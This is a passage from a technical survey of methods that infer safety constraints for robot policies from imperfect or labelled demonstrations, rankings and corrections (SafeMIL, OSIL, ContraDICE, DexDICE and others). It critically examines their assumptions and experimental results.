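| Ant, speed limit | 38.5 | 25.7 | 41.0 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Circle near a boundary | 83.4 | 4.8 | 65.4 | 39.2 | 0.94 |
| Reach goals | 10.3 | 11.0 | 11.1 | 5.6 | 1.46 |
| Press buttons | −10.7 | −15.1 | −11.1 | −10.3 | 0.95 |

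T-REX here is a version of an older method that compares single trajectories instead of bags. On the circle task, T-REX's cost was about an eighth of SafeMIL's. On the button task, every method was safer than the reference, but SafeMIL was no safer than plain copying. SafeMIL was clearly the best method on the three speed-limit tasks and the safest at reaching goals.

Burnwal and colleagues summarise the results as a median improvement of 3.7 times over the best alternative, but this ratio means little because each reported cost is the difference from a reference policy's cost. On the Ant task, reported costs of 25.7 for the alternative and 0.9 for their method look like a nearly thirtyfold improvement. If the reference policy's cost were 10, the actual costs would be 35.7 and 10.9, an improvement of just over three times.

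The selection of the data also made the task easier. The labelled trajectories came from the most costly quarter of a public collection and the safe ones from the least costly quarter, with nothing in between. For the Walker, the labelled trajectories had an average cost of 325 and the safe ones 12. Larger bags made the Swimmer safer, but when the task was to reach goals, bags of one or eight trajectories did slightly better than larger ones.

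### OSIL: staying close to successful demonstrators

Many real drives are neither perfectly safe nor very dangerous, so *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) kept high-reward unlabelled trajectories regardless of their cost.

OSIL's cost model consists of an encoder and a linear model. The encoder turns each step into a vector, and is trained to give similar vectors to steps from the same short stretch and dissimilar vectors to steps from different stretches. The linear model then turns each vector into a cost between 0 and 1. It is trained with the same comparison loss as SafeMIL, but on one labelled and one unlabelled trajectory at a time. The loss treats the labelled trajectory as the worse one in every pair. This is sometimes wrong, because the unlabelled set also includes dangerous trajectories, but it only has to be right on average.

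Neighbouring steps receive similar lists, so they tend to receive similar costs. This probably helps when danger builds up over several steps, but it may make harmless steps next to a violation look costly. Without the encoder's extra training, the policies had higher costs on average, though not for the Swimmer.

The next problem is how to earn a high reward without knowing what the reward is. OSIL relies on a lower bound. Let J(π) be the expected reward of the learned policy and J(π_U) that of the demonstrators. Then

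J(π) ≥ J(π_U) − (2ε / (1 − γ)) √D

D is the largest KL divergence, over all states, between the demonstrators' and the learner's choices of action, and ε is the most that any single action can change the learner's expected reward compared with its usual behaviour.

The proof adds up the reward the learner loses by acting differently from the demonstrators along their path. In each state, one can pair the two policies' choices so that they differ with probability at most √D. The learner loses at most 2ε each time they differ, and summing over the discounted steps gives the factor 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and D = 0.01, the learner could lose up to 20 units of reward.

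Maximising this lower bound means making D as small as possible, which amounts to imitating the demonstrators. OSIL therefore minimises

−average log π(a | s) over the unlabelled steps + α Q(s₀, π(s₀))

The first term is ordinary copying. In the second, Q is the total learned cost that the algorithm predicts will follow from the policy's first action. The weight α rises when the predicted cost of the policy's first actions is higher than that of the demonstrators', and falls when it is lower. Unlike SafeMIL, OSIL can therefore move away from the recorded actions if their predicted cost is high.

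The bound guarantees a good reward only if the demonstrators earned one, because a policy that stays close to clumsy demonstrators will also be clumsy. The copying term also controls the average divergence rather than the largest, so the guarantee does not cover states that the demonstrators rarely visited. Burnwal and colleagues name OSIL's need for many high-reward trajectories as its main limitation.

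The experiments with OSIL used the same six tasks, again with 50 labelled trajectories. They compared OSIL with plain copying, SafeDICE, a method that weights the data with a classifier, and a method that learns a reward from pairs of trajectories. Averaged over the tasks, OSIL's cost relative to a fully informed reference was nearly 2.8 times lower than that of the best alternative, and its reward was similar.

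SafeDICE did about as well as plain copying on most of these tasks. Burnwal and colleagues suggest this is because SafeDICE assumes the unlabelled data contain only clearly safe and clearly unsafe behaviour. That can't be the whole explanation, because SafeDICE still did worse than plain copying on the Swimmer with the SafeMIL data, which contained no intermediate trajectories.

### Few labels and wrong labels

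All these methods can work with fewer labels, within limits. Jang and colleagues reduced the number of labelled trajectories for one robot from 50 to 20, 10 and 5, and SafeDICE's lead over the alternatives grew. Burnwal and colleagues tested OSIL on the circle task with the same four numbers of labelled trajectories. Safety declined gradually as the number fell, but OSIL remained the best method throughout.

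The main danger with few labels is that the labelled set may miss some kinds of violation. If 10% of violations involve running a red light, a random sample of five labelled drives has a 59% chance of including no such violation, whereas a sample of 50 has a 0.5% chance. If running red lights occurs only in the unlabelled set, the comparison loss pushes its cost towards zero, which is worse than ignoring the violation.

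Random labelling errors do less harm. Suppose a share ν of the labelled trajectories are really random draws from the unlabelled set. The average number of times a step occurs in a labelled trajectory becomes (1 − ν)f_N + νf_U, and its difference from f_U becomes

(1 − ν)(f_N − f_U)

The errors make every difference smaller but don't reverse any of them. With unlimited data, the learned cost would stay the same even if half the labels were wrong. With 50 labelled trajectories, smaller differences are harder to distinguish from noise.

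Burnwal and colleagues tested how wrong labels affect OSIL on the circle task by replacing 10%, 20% or 50% of the labelled trajectories with trajectories drawn from the unlabelled set. Performance declined as the replaced share grew, but with 20% wrong labels OSIL still did better than the alternatives. This supports using labels from careless supervisors, but not from biased ones. If a supervisor always flags one harmless habit, f_N rises for that habit alone, and more labels strengthen the error.

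### When one label covers clumsy and dangerous behaviour

A driving examiner gives the same "fail" to a candidate who speeds and to one who needs six attempts to reverse into a parking space. Suppose a researcher uses recordings of 50 failed tests as the labelled set, and each recording contains speeding, repeated parking attempts or neither. The last column shows what a model would learn from the comparison loss with very large bags.

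| Behaviour | Share of failed tests | Share of unlabelled drives | Learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding | 20% | 25% | low |
| Repeated parking attempts | 80% | 15% | high |
| Neither | 0% | 60% | low |

The algorithm learns that a second attempt at parking is dangerous and that speeding is fine. Although every label was correct, it has inferred a spurious constraint from the candidates' lack of skill and missed a real one. It would penalize speeding only if speeding accounted for more than 25% of the failures, and even then it would keep penalizing second attempts at parking if they made up more than 15%.

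Burnwal and colleagues ran a similar test on the circle and goal tasks with a labelled set that contained both costly and low-reward trajectories. Neither OSIL nor the alternatives learned a safe policy. Their policies kept the high-reward behaviour that dominated the unlabelled data, including its violations. The researchers explain that a robot can fail in many ways, such as standing still, circling or heading in the wrong direction, so the few labelled trajectories could not cover all of them and still include enough dangerous behaviour.

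In their main experiments, the SafeDICE and SafeMIL papers avoid confusing incompetence with unsafe behaviour by defining a non-preferred trajectory as one that earns a high reward but breaks the constraints. Real labels may not fit this definition. Both papers suggest recordings of car accidents as a natural source of labels, but both incompetent and reckless drivers have accidents, and a trip that ends in a crash would probably not earn a high reward.

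Selecting only successful violators can also create the opposite confusion, in which skill is mistaken for a violation. In the SafeMIL data for the Ant, the trajectories labelled unsafe earned an average reward of 2,865, compared with 1,865 for the safe ones. The inferred cost function could have penalised any skilled movement that was more common in the trajectories labelled unsafe, even if it broke no limit.

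### ContraDICE: imitating good behaviour and avoiding bad

Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, add a small set of good demonstrations. Their method, ContraDICE, minimises

D(d ‖ d_G) − α D(d ‖ d_B)

where d_G and d_B describe the good and bad demonstrators' behaviour. The first term pulls the learner towards the good demonstrators, and the second pushes it away from the bad ones with strength α.

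A convex function has a single valley, so an algorithm that keeps moving downhill finds the best solution. Each divergence is convex in d, but subtracting one convex function from another can produce several valleys. Writing out the two divergences shows when this happens:

(1 − α) Σ d log d − Σ d (log d_G − α log d_B)

The second sum is linear in d, so it doesn't affect convexity. The first is convex as long as 1 − α is not negative, so the whole expression is convex if α is at most 1. This holds because both KL divergences contain the term d log d, which partly cancels. Other measures of difference lack this property, and with them the expression can curve downward wherever the good demonstrators never go.

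Suppose good demonstrators take the short route on 20% of trips and bad ones on 50%. With α = 0, the learner copies the good demonstrators' 20%. With α = 0.5, the best share of short trips is about 6%, and with α = 1 the learner never takes the short route. With α = 2, "always long" is still the best solution, but "always short" becomes a local optimum. An algorithm that starts with more than 80% short trips will end up taking the short route every time. Hoang and colleagues tried α values of 1 and above with a modified formula, and it did not work well.

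In the main tests, ContraDICE had a single good trajectory, 10 or 25 bad ones and a large unlabelled set. The tasks were four simulated robots that had to move forward, four tasks for a robotic hand and one in a simulated kitchen, each with two datasets. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is roughly expert, the average scores were:

| Method | Labelled data | Average score |
|---|---|---|
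| ContraDICE | good and bad | 94.1 |
| ContraDICE with α = 0 | good | 78.8 |
| ReCOIL | good | 56.6 |
| SafeDICE | bad | 19.5 |
| DWBC-GB | good and bad | 9.2 |

The first two rows give the fairest estimate of what the bad examples contributed. The gain was large for some datasets and negligible for others. On one dataset for moving an object with the hand, the score rose from 34.5 to 92.1, but on one for opening a door it was about 105 with or without the bad examples. Ten bad trajectories were enough to reach the best performance. Hoang and colleagues estimate that two to five bad trajectories helped about as much as one good one.

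SafeDICE's score is weak evidence of its usefulness for safety, because it received no good trajectories and its unlabelled data were mostly bad. If 97% of the behaviour is bad, SafeDICE has to divide by 1 − 0.97, which multiplies any error in subtracting the bad behaviour by about 33.

None of these tests measured safety. For the four moving robots, the "bad" demonstrations came from programs that acted at random or were only moderately skilled. Some of the bad demonstrations for the hand were recordings of people. ContraDICE therefore learned to avoid clumsiness, which it had to do to score higher. If its bad set contained both clumsy and dangerous behaviour, it would avoid whatever distinguished that set from the good one, and nobody could tell from the result which differences concerned safety.

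### Separate labels for safety and skill

Labelling each demonstration separately for safety and skill could avoid confusing the two. Seo and colleagues use labels of this kind in DexDICE, which uses safe demonstrators to learn where it may act and high-performing ones to learn what to aim for.

The experiments tested DexDICE on 38 simulated tasks with ten trajectories of each kind. DexDICE stayed within the cost limit on 31 tasks, and on 19 of those it earned or tied for the most reward among the methods that stayed within the limit. A variant that also imitated how often the safe demonstrators took each action stayed within the limit on 32 tasks but earned the most reward on only nine. The comparison roughly indicates how much reward is lost when a policy copies careful demonstrators' habits along with their limits.

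On six tasks, the researchers also varied the demonstrators' skill and safety separately. They changed the share of skilled demonstrators in the safe set from 95% to 5%, then did the same with the share of safe demonstrators in the high-performing set. DexDICE remained safe and earned a high reward except when only about 5% of the high-performing demonstrators were safe. The two sets then had too little behaviour in common, and with only two safe trajectories, DexDICE could not reliably estimate which actions were safe.

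Wrong labels are a greater threat here than missing ones, because a violation in the safe set makes the forbidden action available. DexDICE therefore excludes the 1% of steps in the safe set that a classifier rates as least typical of it. Seo and colleagues report that the method tolerated moderate corruption of the safe set. But a violation common to many "safe" demonstrators would look typical to the classifier and remain in the set.

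In the test on a real robot, one person used a joystick to drive the robot around two obstacles. Ten fast runs and ten careful ones were labelled, and another 94 were left unlabelled. DexDICE reached the goal in all ten trials, took 17 seconds on average and never came too close to an obstacle. A policy that copied only the careful runs reached the goal eight times, took 36 seconds and spent 3.8% of its time too close to the obstacles, so safe demonstrations alone did not guarantee a safe policy.

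### Learning a constraint or only a policy

SafeDICE, UNIQ, ContraDICE and DexDICE return a policy that chooses actions for the recorded task, but not a constraint that specifies which actions are forbidden. SafeMIL and OSIL also return a cost for each step, which a different robot or a planner with a new goal could in principle use.

Those costs have no natural zero, so they are not yet constraints in the usual sense. The comparison loss depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding 0.1 to the cost of every step raises the scores of two stretches of equal length by the same amount, so the loss does not change. The learned cost can therefore rank steps, but someone still has to choose the threshold above which a step is forbidden, or the budget for a whole trajectory.

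Burnwal and colleagues compared OSIL's learned cost with the true one. The total for each trajectory matched well on three of the six tasks and partly on the other three. A matching total does not show that the model assigned cost to the right steps, since costs on the wrong steps could add up to the same number. They also trained OSIL with the true cost, which made almost no difference for the speed limits and gave better results on the circle task. On the goal and button tasks, the learned cost produced safe policies that earned less reward, which suggests that it penalised some harmless behaviour. They did not test whether the cost learned on one task or robot would work on another.

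Seo and colleagues avoid learning a cost because many different costs can explain the same demonstrations. Quan and colleagues accept that difficulty to get constraints that transfer. Which approach to choose depends on what will change after training. If the robot and its task stay the same, a safe policy may be enough. If the goal moves to the other side of the wet patch, a policy trained for the old goal does not specify which new routes are allowed.

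## Rankings, corrections and varied tasks

The label "unsafe" does not show how serious a violation was. People can often make more precise judgments, such as that one trip was much worse than another or that a robot should move further left, even if they cannot perform the task themselves. Someone who cannot climb a ladder can still watch a robot climb one and judge that it did nothing wrong. Rankings and corrections can therefore supply evidence that the demonstrators' own trips lack.

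### Ranking groups of trips

In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) assume that a person sorts recordings into groups, such as good, bad and very bad. The algorithm knows the task's reward and has a list of features that might carry an additional penalty, such as being inside a marked region. For each feature, it estimates whether the feature is a constraint and how large the penalty is.

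Let R̄ be a trajectory's average reward per step, including penalties. If trajectory i is in a better group than trajectory j, the model gives that ranking the probability

P(i above j) = exp(βR̄ᵢ − m) / [exp(βR̄ᵢ − m) + exp(βR̄ⱼ)]

With m = 0, this is the Bradley–Terry model that SafeMIL also uses. The margin m is larger for groups that the person considers further apart. The ranking has a probability above one half only if the better trajectory's average reward exceeds the other's by more than m/β, so large margins lead to large penalties. The likelihood multiplies these probabilities over every pair of recordings from different groups. Three groups of 60 recordings each give 10,800 comparisons, although nobody compared two recordings directly.

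The algorithm searches for the best penalties without having to train a policy. It repeatedly changes one estimate at random. It keeps a change that raises the likelihood, and keeps any other change with a probability equal to the ratio of the new likelihood to the old.

Because the formula includes the known reward, poor performance alone can explain a low ranking. Suppose the short route has a total reward of −10 and the long route −12, and the formula compares total rewards with β = 1 and no margin. If a judge ranks a long trip above a clumsy trip with a reward of −15, the reward alone gives this ranking a probability of 95%, so no penalty is needed to explain it. If the judge also ranks the long trip above a short one, the reward alone gives that ranking a probability of only 12%, and a penalty of 5 on the short route raises it to 95%. Each such comparison multiplies the odds of this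 penalty over no penalty by about eight. If the short route is merely hard to climb, the judge should rank a successful climb above the long trip, which would make the penalty less likely.

Averaging the reward over steps weakens this protection. A trip of 20 steps with a reward of −1 each has the same average as a trip of ten such steps, so the average doesn't reflect the wasted time. If people put the slow trip in a lower group, the algorithm may have to infer a nonexistent penalty to account for the difference.

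Papadimitriou and Brown tested the method on recordings of trained programs. In a navigation task with two forbidden regions, the true penalties were 10 and 100. Without margins, the algorithm identified both constraints but underestimated the larger penalty. The estimate improved when the researchers specified that the gap between "bad" and "very bad" was about four times the gap between "good" and "bad". They took that ratio from the true rewards, which a real judge would not know.

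They also compared the method with the soft-constraint method of Gaurav and colleagues on two running robots, each with a hidden limit on how far it could go:

| Robot and true limit | Method | Mean squared error of the limit | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah, 8 | soft constraints | 69.7 | 5.7 hours |
| Half-Cheetah, 8 | ranked groups | 0.07 | 55 minutes |
| Ant, 10 | soft constraints | 103.4 | 6.3 hours |
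| Ant, 10 | ranked groups | 0.20 | 53 minutes |

A squared error of 69.7 means that the soft-constraint method typically missed the limit by about eight units, and it tended to place it near where the robots started. But the ranking method had 100 good and 100 bad recordings, sorted correctly, while the soft-constraint method had 200 recordings presented as good, some of which broke the constraint. The comparison therefore shows more about how much correct rankings help than about which algorithm is better.

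No people ranked anything in these tests, so it is unclear whether human judges would distinguish clumsy trips from forbidden ones. Sorting recordings into groups also multiplies mistakes. With two groups of 100, putting one recording in the wrong group produces about 100 wrong comparisons. A finite β limits the damage because a wrong comparison then makes the true constraint less likely but doesn't rule it out.

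### From an order to a limit

A ranking shows which trips are worse, but checking a soft constraint requires comparing their average cost with a budget. Suppose a policy produces nine trips that cost 0 and one that costs 100, for an average of 10, and the budget is 5. A model that gives the bad trip a cost of 20 ranks all ten trips correctly, but it puts the average at 2, so the policy appears to meet the constraint when its true average cost is twice the budget.

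In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) argue that real costs often have this shape because one failure leads to others. For example, a robot that has hit an obstacle is likely to remain in danger for a while. The Bradley–Terry model tends to infer more symmetrical costs, so it underestimates the average cost and makes the constraint too loose.

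Their remedy combines rankings with safe and unsafe labels. They treat each label as a comparison with an imaginary trajectory exactly at the limit, whose learned cost is zero. Their training pushes the cost of unsafe trajectories above a chosen positive value, rather than just above zero as ordinary training would. They call the interval between zero and that value a "dead zone", and prove that it gives every unsafe trajectory a higher learned cost throughout training than ordinary training would. In their experiments on standard simulated tasks, the method was safer and earned more reward than the alternatives.

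The proof does not show that the costs reach their true size, so the result still depends on the width of the dead zone. It also assumes that the labels are about safety. If a judge marks clumsy trips as unsafe, the dead zone raises their costs too.

### Correcting a robot while it moves

Comparing two bad trips can be difficult, and showing a robot which way to go is often easier. In *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) infer a constraint from the direction of such corrections, ignoring their strength.

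The robot plans a few steps ahead, takes the first step and plans again. It represents the constraint as g ≤ 0, where g is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights, and chooses the plan that minimises

task cost − γ log(−g)

The second term grows without limit as the plan approaches the learned boundary, and γ sets how much caution counts.

Xie and colleagues assume that, on average, a correction points in a direction that would lower this total if g were the person's own constraint. They also assume that the person intervenes before the robot's plan crosses that constraint, since correcting a car after a crash is useless. Both assumptions can be written as linear inequalities in the weights, so every correction rules out some possible constraints.

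The robot's plan already balances the task against the learned boundary, so a push towards a longer path suggests that the boundary is too loose there, and a push towards a shorter path suggests that it is too strict. Corrections can therefore help to fix both missed and spurious constraints. Supervisors can also direct the robot towards the ladder even if they cannot climb it themselves.

After each cut, the robot tries the weights at the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits in the remaining space. With r unknown weights, the next cut then removes at least a fraction 1/r of the volume, whatever its direction. The number of corrections needed is therefore at most

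log(V_target / V_start) / log(1 − 1/r), rounded up

where V_start is the volume of the initial space and V_target the volume of a ball of acceptable weights. For a simulated pendulum with two unknown weights, this gives 16 corrections. (The published figure of about 17 omits a factor of π.) In 50 runs with simulated corrections, the method needed 11.8 on average. A method that also used the strength of each correction needed 240.

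The researchers then recruited 15 people at Arizona State University. In two computer games, the participants used a keyboard to correct a drone flying through a narrow gate and a robot arm reaching through a slot. They also corrected a real arm by hand as it moved and poured water into a sink. Each person had ten trials of each game and five with the real arm.

| Task | Successful trials | Average corrections in a successful trial |
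|---|---|---|
| Drone through a gate | 89.3% | 15.7 |
| Arm through a slot | 89.3% | 16.5 |
| Pouring water | 84.0% | 6.9 |

A drone trial succeeded only if the drone reached its targets six times in a row without a collision. A game trial failed if the person gave up or needed more than 25 corrections. These results are encouraging for first-time users, none of whom had to fly the drone themselves.

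Most failures came from corrections in the wrong direction. In one example, a participant pushed the drone up at the start, whereas successful participants usually pushed it down to pass through the gate. If a wrong correction rules out the true constraint, later corrections cannot restore it. The same problem arises in the maximum-entropy likelihood, where one violation eliminates a real rule. A late correction also causes errors, because the algorithm assumes that the robot's plan was still safe.

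Xie and colleagues suggest allowing some tolerance in each cut, or screening out mistaken corrections first. Some of the same researchers later developed a more robust version for learning rewards, described in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). It collects people's comparisons of trajectories in batches and decides where to cut by a vote within each batch. The cut is deliberately conservative, and the researchers prove that it limits the damage from false answers. They have not applied the method to constraints.

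Correct feedback can still produce an incomplete constraint. In the drone game, all the targets were higher than the gate, so people mostly corrected the drone near the gate's top edge. The learned boundary matched that edge but little of the rest of the gate. A drone using this constraint would fail if the target were below the gate.

### Why varied tasks help

More varied targets would have led the drone to the other edges. Varied targets also help with ordinary demonstrations, because a real rule applies whatever the goal is, but much accidental avoidance disappears when the goal changes. Suppose people have a reason to cross a free patch of floor on one task in five. The chance that nobody has crossed it is 80% after one task, 11% after ten independent tasks and 1% after 20.

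Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, build an inference method on this idea. Their example is a kitchen robot that should not break plates, whether it is making toast or cleaning up. For each task k, the algorithm trains a policy πₖ to earn as much of that task's reward as the current constraint allows. It then looks for one cost function c for all the tasks:

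maximise over c the sum over k of [J(πₖ, c) − J(πₖᴱ, c)], subject to J(πₖᴱ, c) ≤ 0 for every k

J is a policy's expected total cost and πₖᴱ is the demonstrator's policy on task k. Costs can be negative here, so a total of zero can include steps with nonzero cost. In practice the algorithm also includes the policies from earlier rounds. Marking a place as costly raises the objective only if the learners visit it more than the demonstrators do over all tasks together.

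The main test used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. Each of the ten tasks led from one of two starting points on the left to a cell on the right. The learner could walk through the walls, but the demonstrators, which were programs trained with the true constraint, had learned not to. Given demonstrations of one task, the algorithm inferred spurious walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks, but given demonstrations of all ten, it recovered most of the real maze.

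Learning ten constraints separately and then combining them did not work, whether the researchers averaged them or took the highest cost for each cell. This is understandable, since each constraint reflected only one route. The researchers did not report results for the stricter combination, which keeps a wall only if all ten constraints include it.

Identifying the constraint completely would take far more variety. Kim and colleagues prove that one distinct optimal policy for every combination of state and action is enough, if each policy is limited by the constraint and none is a mixture of the others. A 5×5 grid with four actions would need 100 such policies. They consider this unrealistic and prove a weaker result for tasks drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Given enough tasks, a policy trained under the learned constraint will, on average, be nearly as safe and earn nearly as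 much reward as the demonstrator would on a new task from the same distribution. The number of tasks required grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints.

That guarantee holds even when the demonstrator is unskilled, but it does not ensure that the inferred constraint is correct. The learner only has to match what the demonstrator would have achieved, so it can meet the guarantee even if it infers a spurious rule that blocks every better path. Kim and colleagues tested this on a single task by adding random noise to the demonstrators' actions. The learned policy earned more reward than the noisy demonstrators and was just as safe, but the inferred constraint no longer matched the true one. Kim and colleagues did not test flawed demonstrators on several tasks.

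### A deficit that follows the demonstrator

The calculation for the patch of floor assumed that the demonstrator might cross it on each new task. If the demonstrator avoids it on every task, the chance that it remains unvisited stays at 100%. A driver who cannot reverse into tight spaces, for example, will avoid them on every trip. Under the multi-task objective, the learner and demonstrator then differ in the same way on every task, and the evidence for a spurious rule grows with each one.

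This can happen even with perfect demonstrators, as Qadri and colleagues found with a sluggish simulated car. The inference marked extra space around the obstacle as forbidden. Varying the starts and goals did not prevent this, because a new destination does not change how well a car can turn.

Variety helps in such cases only if it changes what the demonstrator has to be able to do. Three parking tasks show the difference, if the driver has a good reason to use the space in each of them:

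| Task | If a rule forbids the space | If the driver cannot reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse into the space | avoids it | avoids it |
| Drive forwards into the same space | avoids it | uses it |
| Reverse into a similar space where parking is known to be allowed | uses it | avoids it |

A hundred tasks of the kind in the top row cannot distinguish between the explanations, but one task of either of the other two kinds may be enough. *DEMONSTRATE* comes close to such a design. For each example task, the unsafe region affects the best path in half of the demonstrations it collects and not in the other half. It uses them to learn the task and its constraints, but the unaffected demonstrations could also test the demonstrator's skill. If the demonstrator makes the same detours in those, the unsafe region is not causing them.

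Sometimes the learner needs to know a demonstrator's deficit. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026) considers a robot that must help another robot whose joints have limited range or speed. The helper first watches someone else carry an object with this partner and infers the partner's limits as constraints. This happens in a space without obstacles, so that the helper does not mistake a feature of the room for a limit of the partner. The helper then takes over on a new task with obstacles. It is right to apply the inferred limits there, since the partner has them in every task. The same recordings would mislead a robot that had to replace the partner.

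Other ways of combining tasks also make a skill that every demonstrator lacks look like a constraint. Liu and colleagues' survey describes a method by Lindner and colleagues (2024) that needs no knowledge of the reward. It requires the learner to behave like a weighted mixture of the demonstrated safe policies and treats everything else as unsafe. If no demonstrator ever reversed into a space, no mixture includes reversing into one, so the method treats it as unsafe. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, a skill missing from every group of demonstrators would look like a constraint that the groups share.

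### Choosing the next task

An algorithm can choose tasks to cover gaps that varied tasks might miss. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* describes a method that selects the start and goal of each new demonstration. It represents the unknown constraint by a Gaussian process, a probability model that gives a best estimate and an uncertainty at every point. The algorithm uses the KKT conditions to find points where demonstrated paths appear to touch a boundary, then fits the process to those points and the estimated slope of the constraint at each one.

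Each round has four steps:

1. Draw several possible constraints from the Gaussian process.
2. On the boundary of each one, find the point where the process is most uncertain.
3. Choose a start and a goal on either side of that point, so that the shortest permitted path between them should press against the boundary there.
4. Collect the demonstrations, add their contact points to the data and update the process.

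Since the shape of the real boundary is unknown, the algorithm chooses two pairs of points for each possible constraint, one for a boundary that bulges outwards and one for a boundary that curves inwards.

The researchers compared this with choosing starts and goals at random. They measured the share of points that each method correctly classified as safe or unsafe:

| Simulated system | Chosen tasks | Random tasks |
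|---|---|---|
| Ground vehicle, constraint 1 | 99.96% | 97.88% |
| Ground vehicle, constraint 2 | 100% | 99.12% |
| Ground vehicle, constraint 3 | 99.56% | 94.92% |
| Quadcopter | 99.19% | 94.23% |

Most of the improvement was near the edges of the obstacles. But a solver computed the demonstrations as locally optimal paths, so they were all as good as the method assumes.

A poor answer could cause a lasting error. If a timid driver turns too early, the KKT conditions may place the boundary too far out, as they do for the walker who keeps away from the pillar. The uncertainty at that point then falls, because in a Gaussian process with fixed settings it depends on where the data are, not on whether they are right. The algorithm is therefore unlikely to query that place again, whereas random selection would sometimes return to it. Even a later path straight through the false boundary might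 not correct the error, because the process is trained on points of contact and a straight path has none.

The choice of tasks may also bring out the demonstrator's weaknesses. The algorithm searches for paths that touch the boundary, and these are often the hardest to follow closely. It also allows some risk that the start or goal is forbidden. For most of these points, the target is an estimated probability of at least 55% that the point is safe, and for some it is only 30%. A solver fails to find a path from a forbidden start, but a person might follow the instruction and violate the constraint.

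If an algorithm treated inability as a possible explanation, it would respond to several failed attempts to reverse into a space by asking the driver to enter it forwards, because an inability to reverse and a constraint on the space predict different answers. The published method does not consider inability, so it selects queries based on uncertainty about where the boundary is, not about why the driver turned.

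### Combining demonstrators who are all imperfect

If one person's deficit appears in every task, people with different deficits may be more informative. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim and colleagues (a different team from the one behind the maze experiment) study this for rewards. A candidate reward r survives if, for every demonstrator k,

best possible total under r − demonstrator k's total under r ≤ εₖ

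where εₖ is that demonstrator's declared shortfall.

They tested this on a 20×20 grid with 20 portals that served as shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew only one portal and ignored the other 19. The researchers measured how far the truly best policy fell short of optimal under the recovered reward, where zero is perfect. This gap fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. A maximum-entropy method barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it treated the demonstrators' shared habit of walking past portals as a preference.

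A test with a language model gave a similar result. Each of five demonstrators could use one of five arithmetic tools correctly and made wrong calls to the others. The researchers trained a model to score responses, then checked how often it scored a fully correct response above one with at most one wrong call. It did so 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% of the time with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

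Part of this carries over to constraints. Chou and colleagues' suboptimality bound δ could differ between demonstrators, as ε does here. Suppose three people make the same journey, and the short route costs 10:

| Cost of the trip | Declared δ | Lowest possible cost of a permitted route |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.30 | 9.2 |
| 13 | 0.25 | 10.4 |
| 15 | 0.40 | 10.7 |

If all three bounds are right, every permitted route has a cost of at least 10.7, so a rule must forbid the short route. The strongest evidence comes from the slowest traveller, while the fastest provides none about this route. Constraint inference therefore doesn't need a near-optimal demonstrator either, as long as there is a tight enough bound on how far some demonstrator falls short of the optimum.

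But combining demonstrators helps less with inferring constraints than with inferring rewards. When the reward is already known, each demonstrator contributes a single lower limit on the cost of a given journey, and only the highest limit matters, so 20 more people with equally loose limits may add nothing. Evidence that routes are allowed does accumulate. If 20 obedient people each use a different portal, they show that all 20 portals are permitted, even if none of them knows the best route.

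Inferring constraints also differs from inferring rewards in that it depends on the demonstrators' obedience. In reward inference, a larger ε can accommodate a bad step, but one step through a forbidden portal makes the inference rule out a hard constraint there, however large δ is. Each demonstrator would therefore also need a declared contamination rate η, which would weaken the evidence from the portals they use.

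Even the shortfalls are rarely known, so Kim and colleagues suggest starting with large values of ε and lowering them while checking performance on separate data. For a constraint, that check requires some trips already known to have followed or broken the rule.
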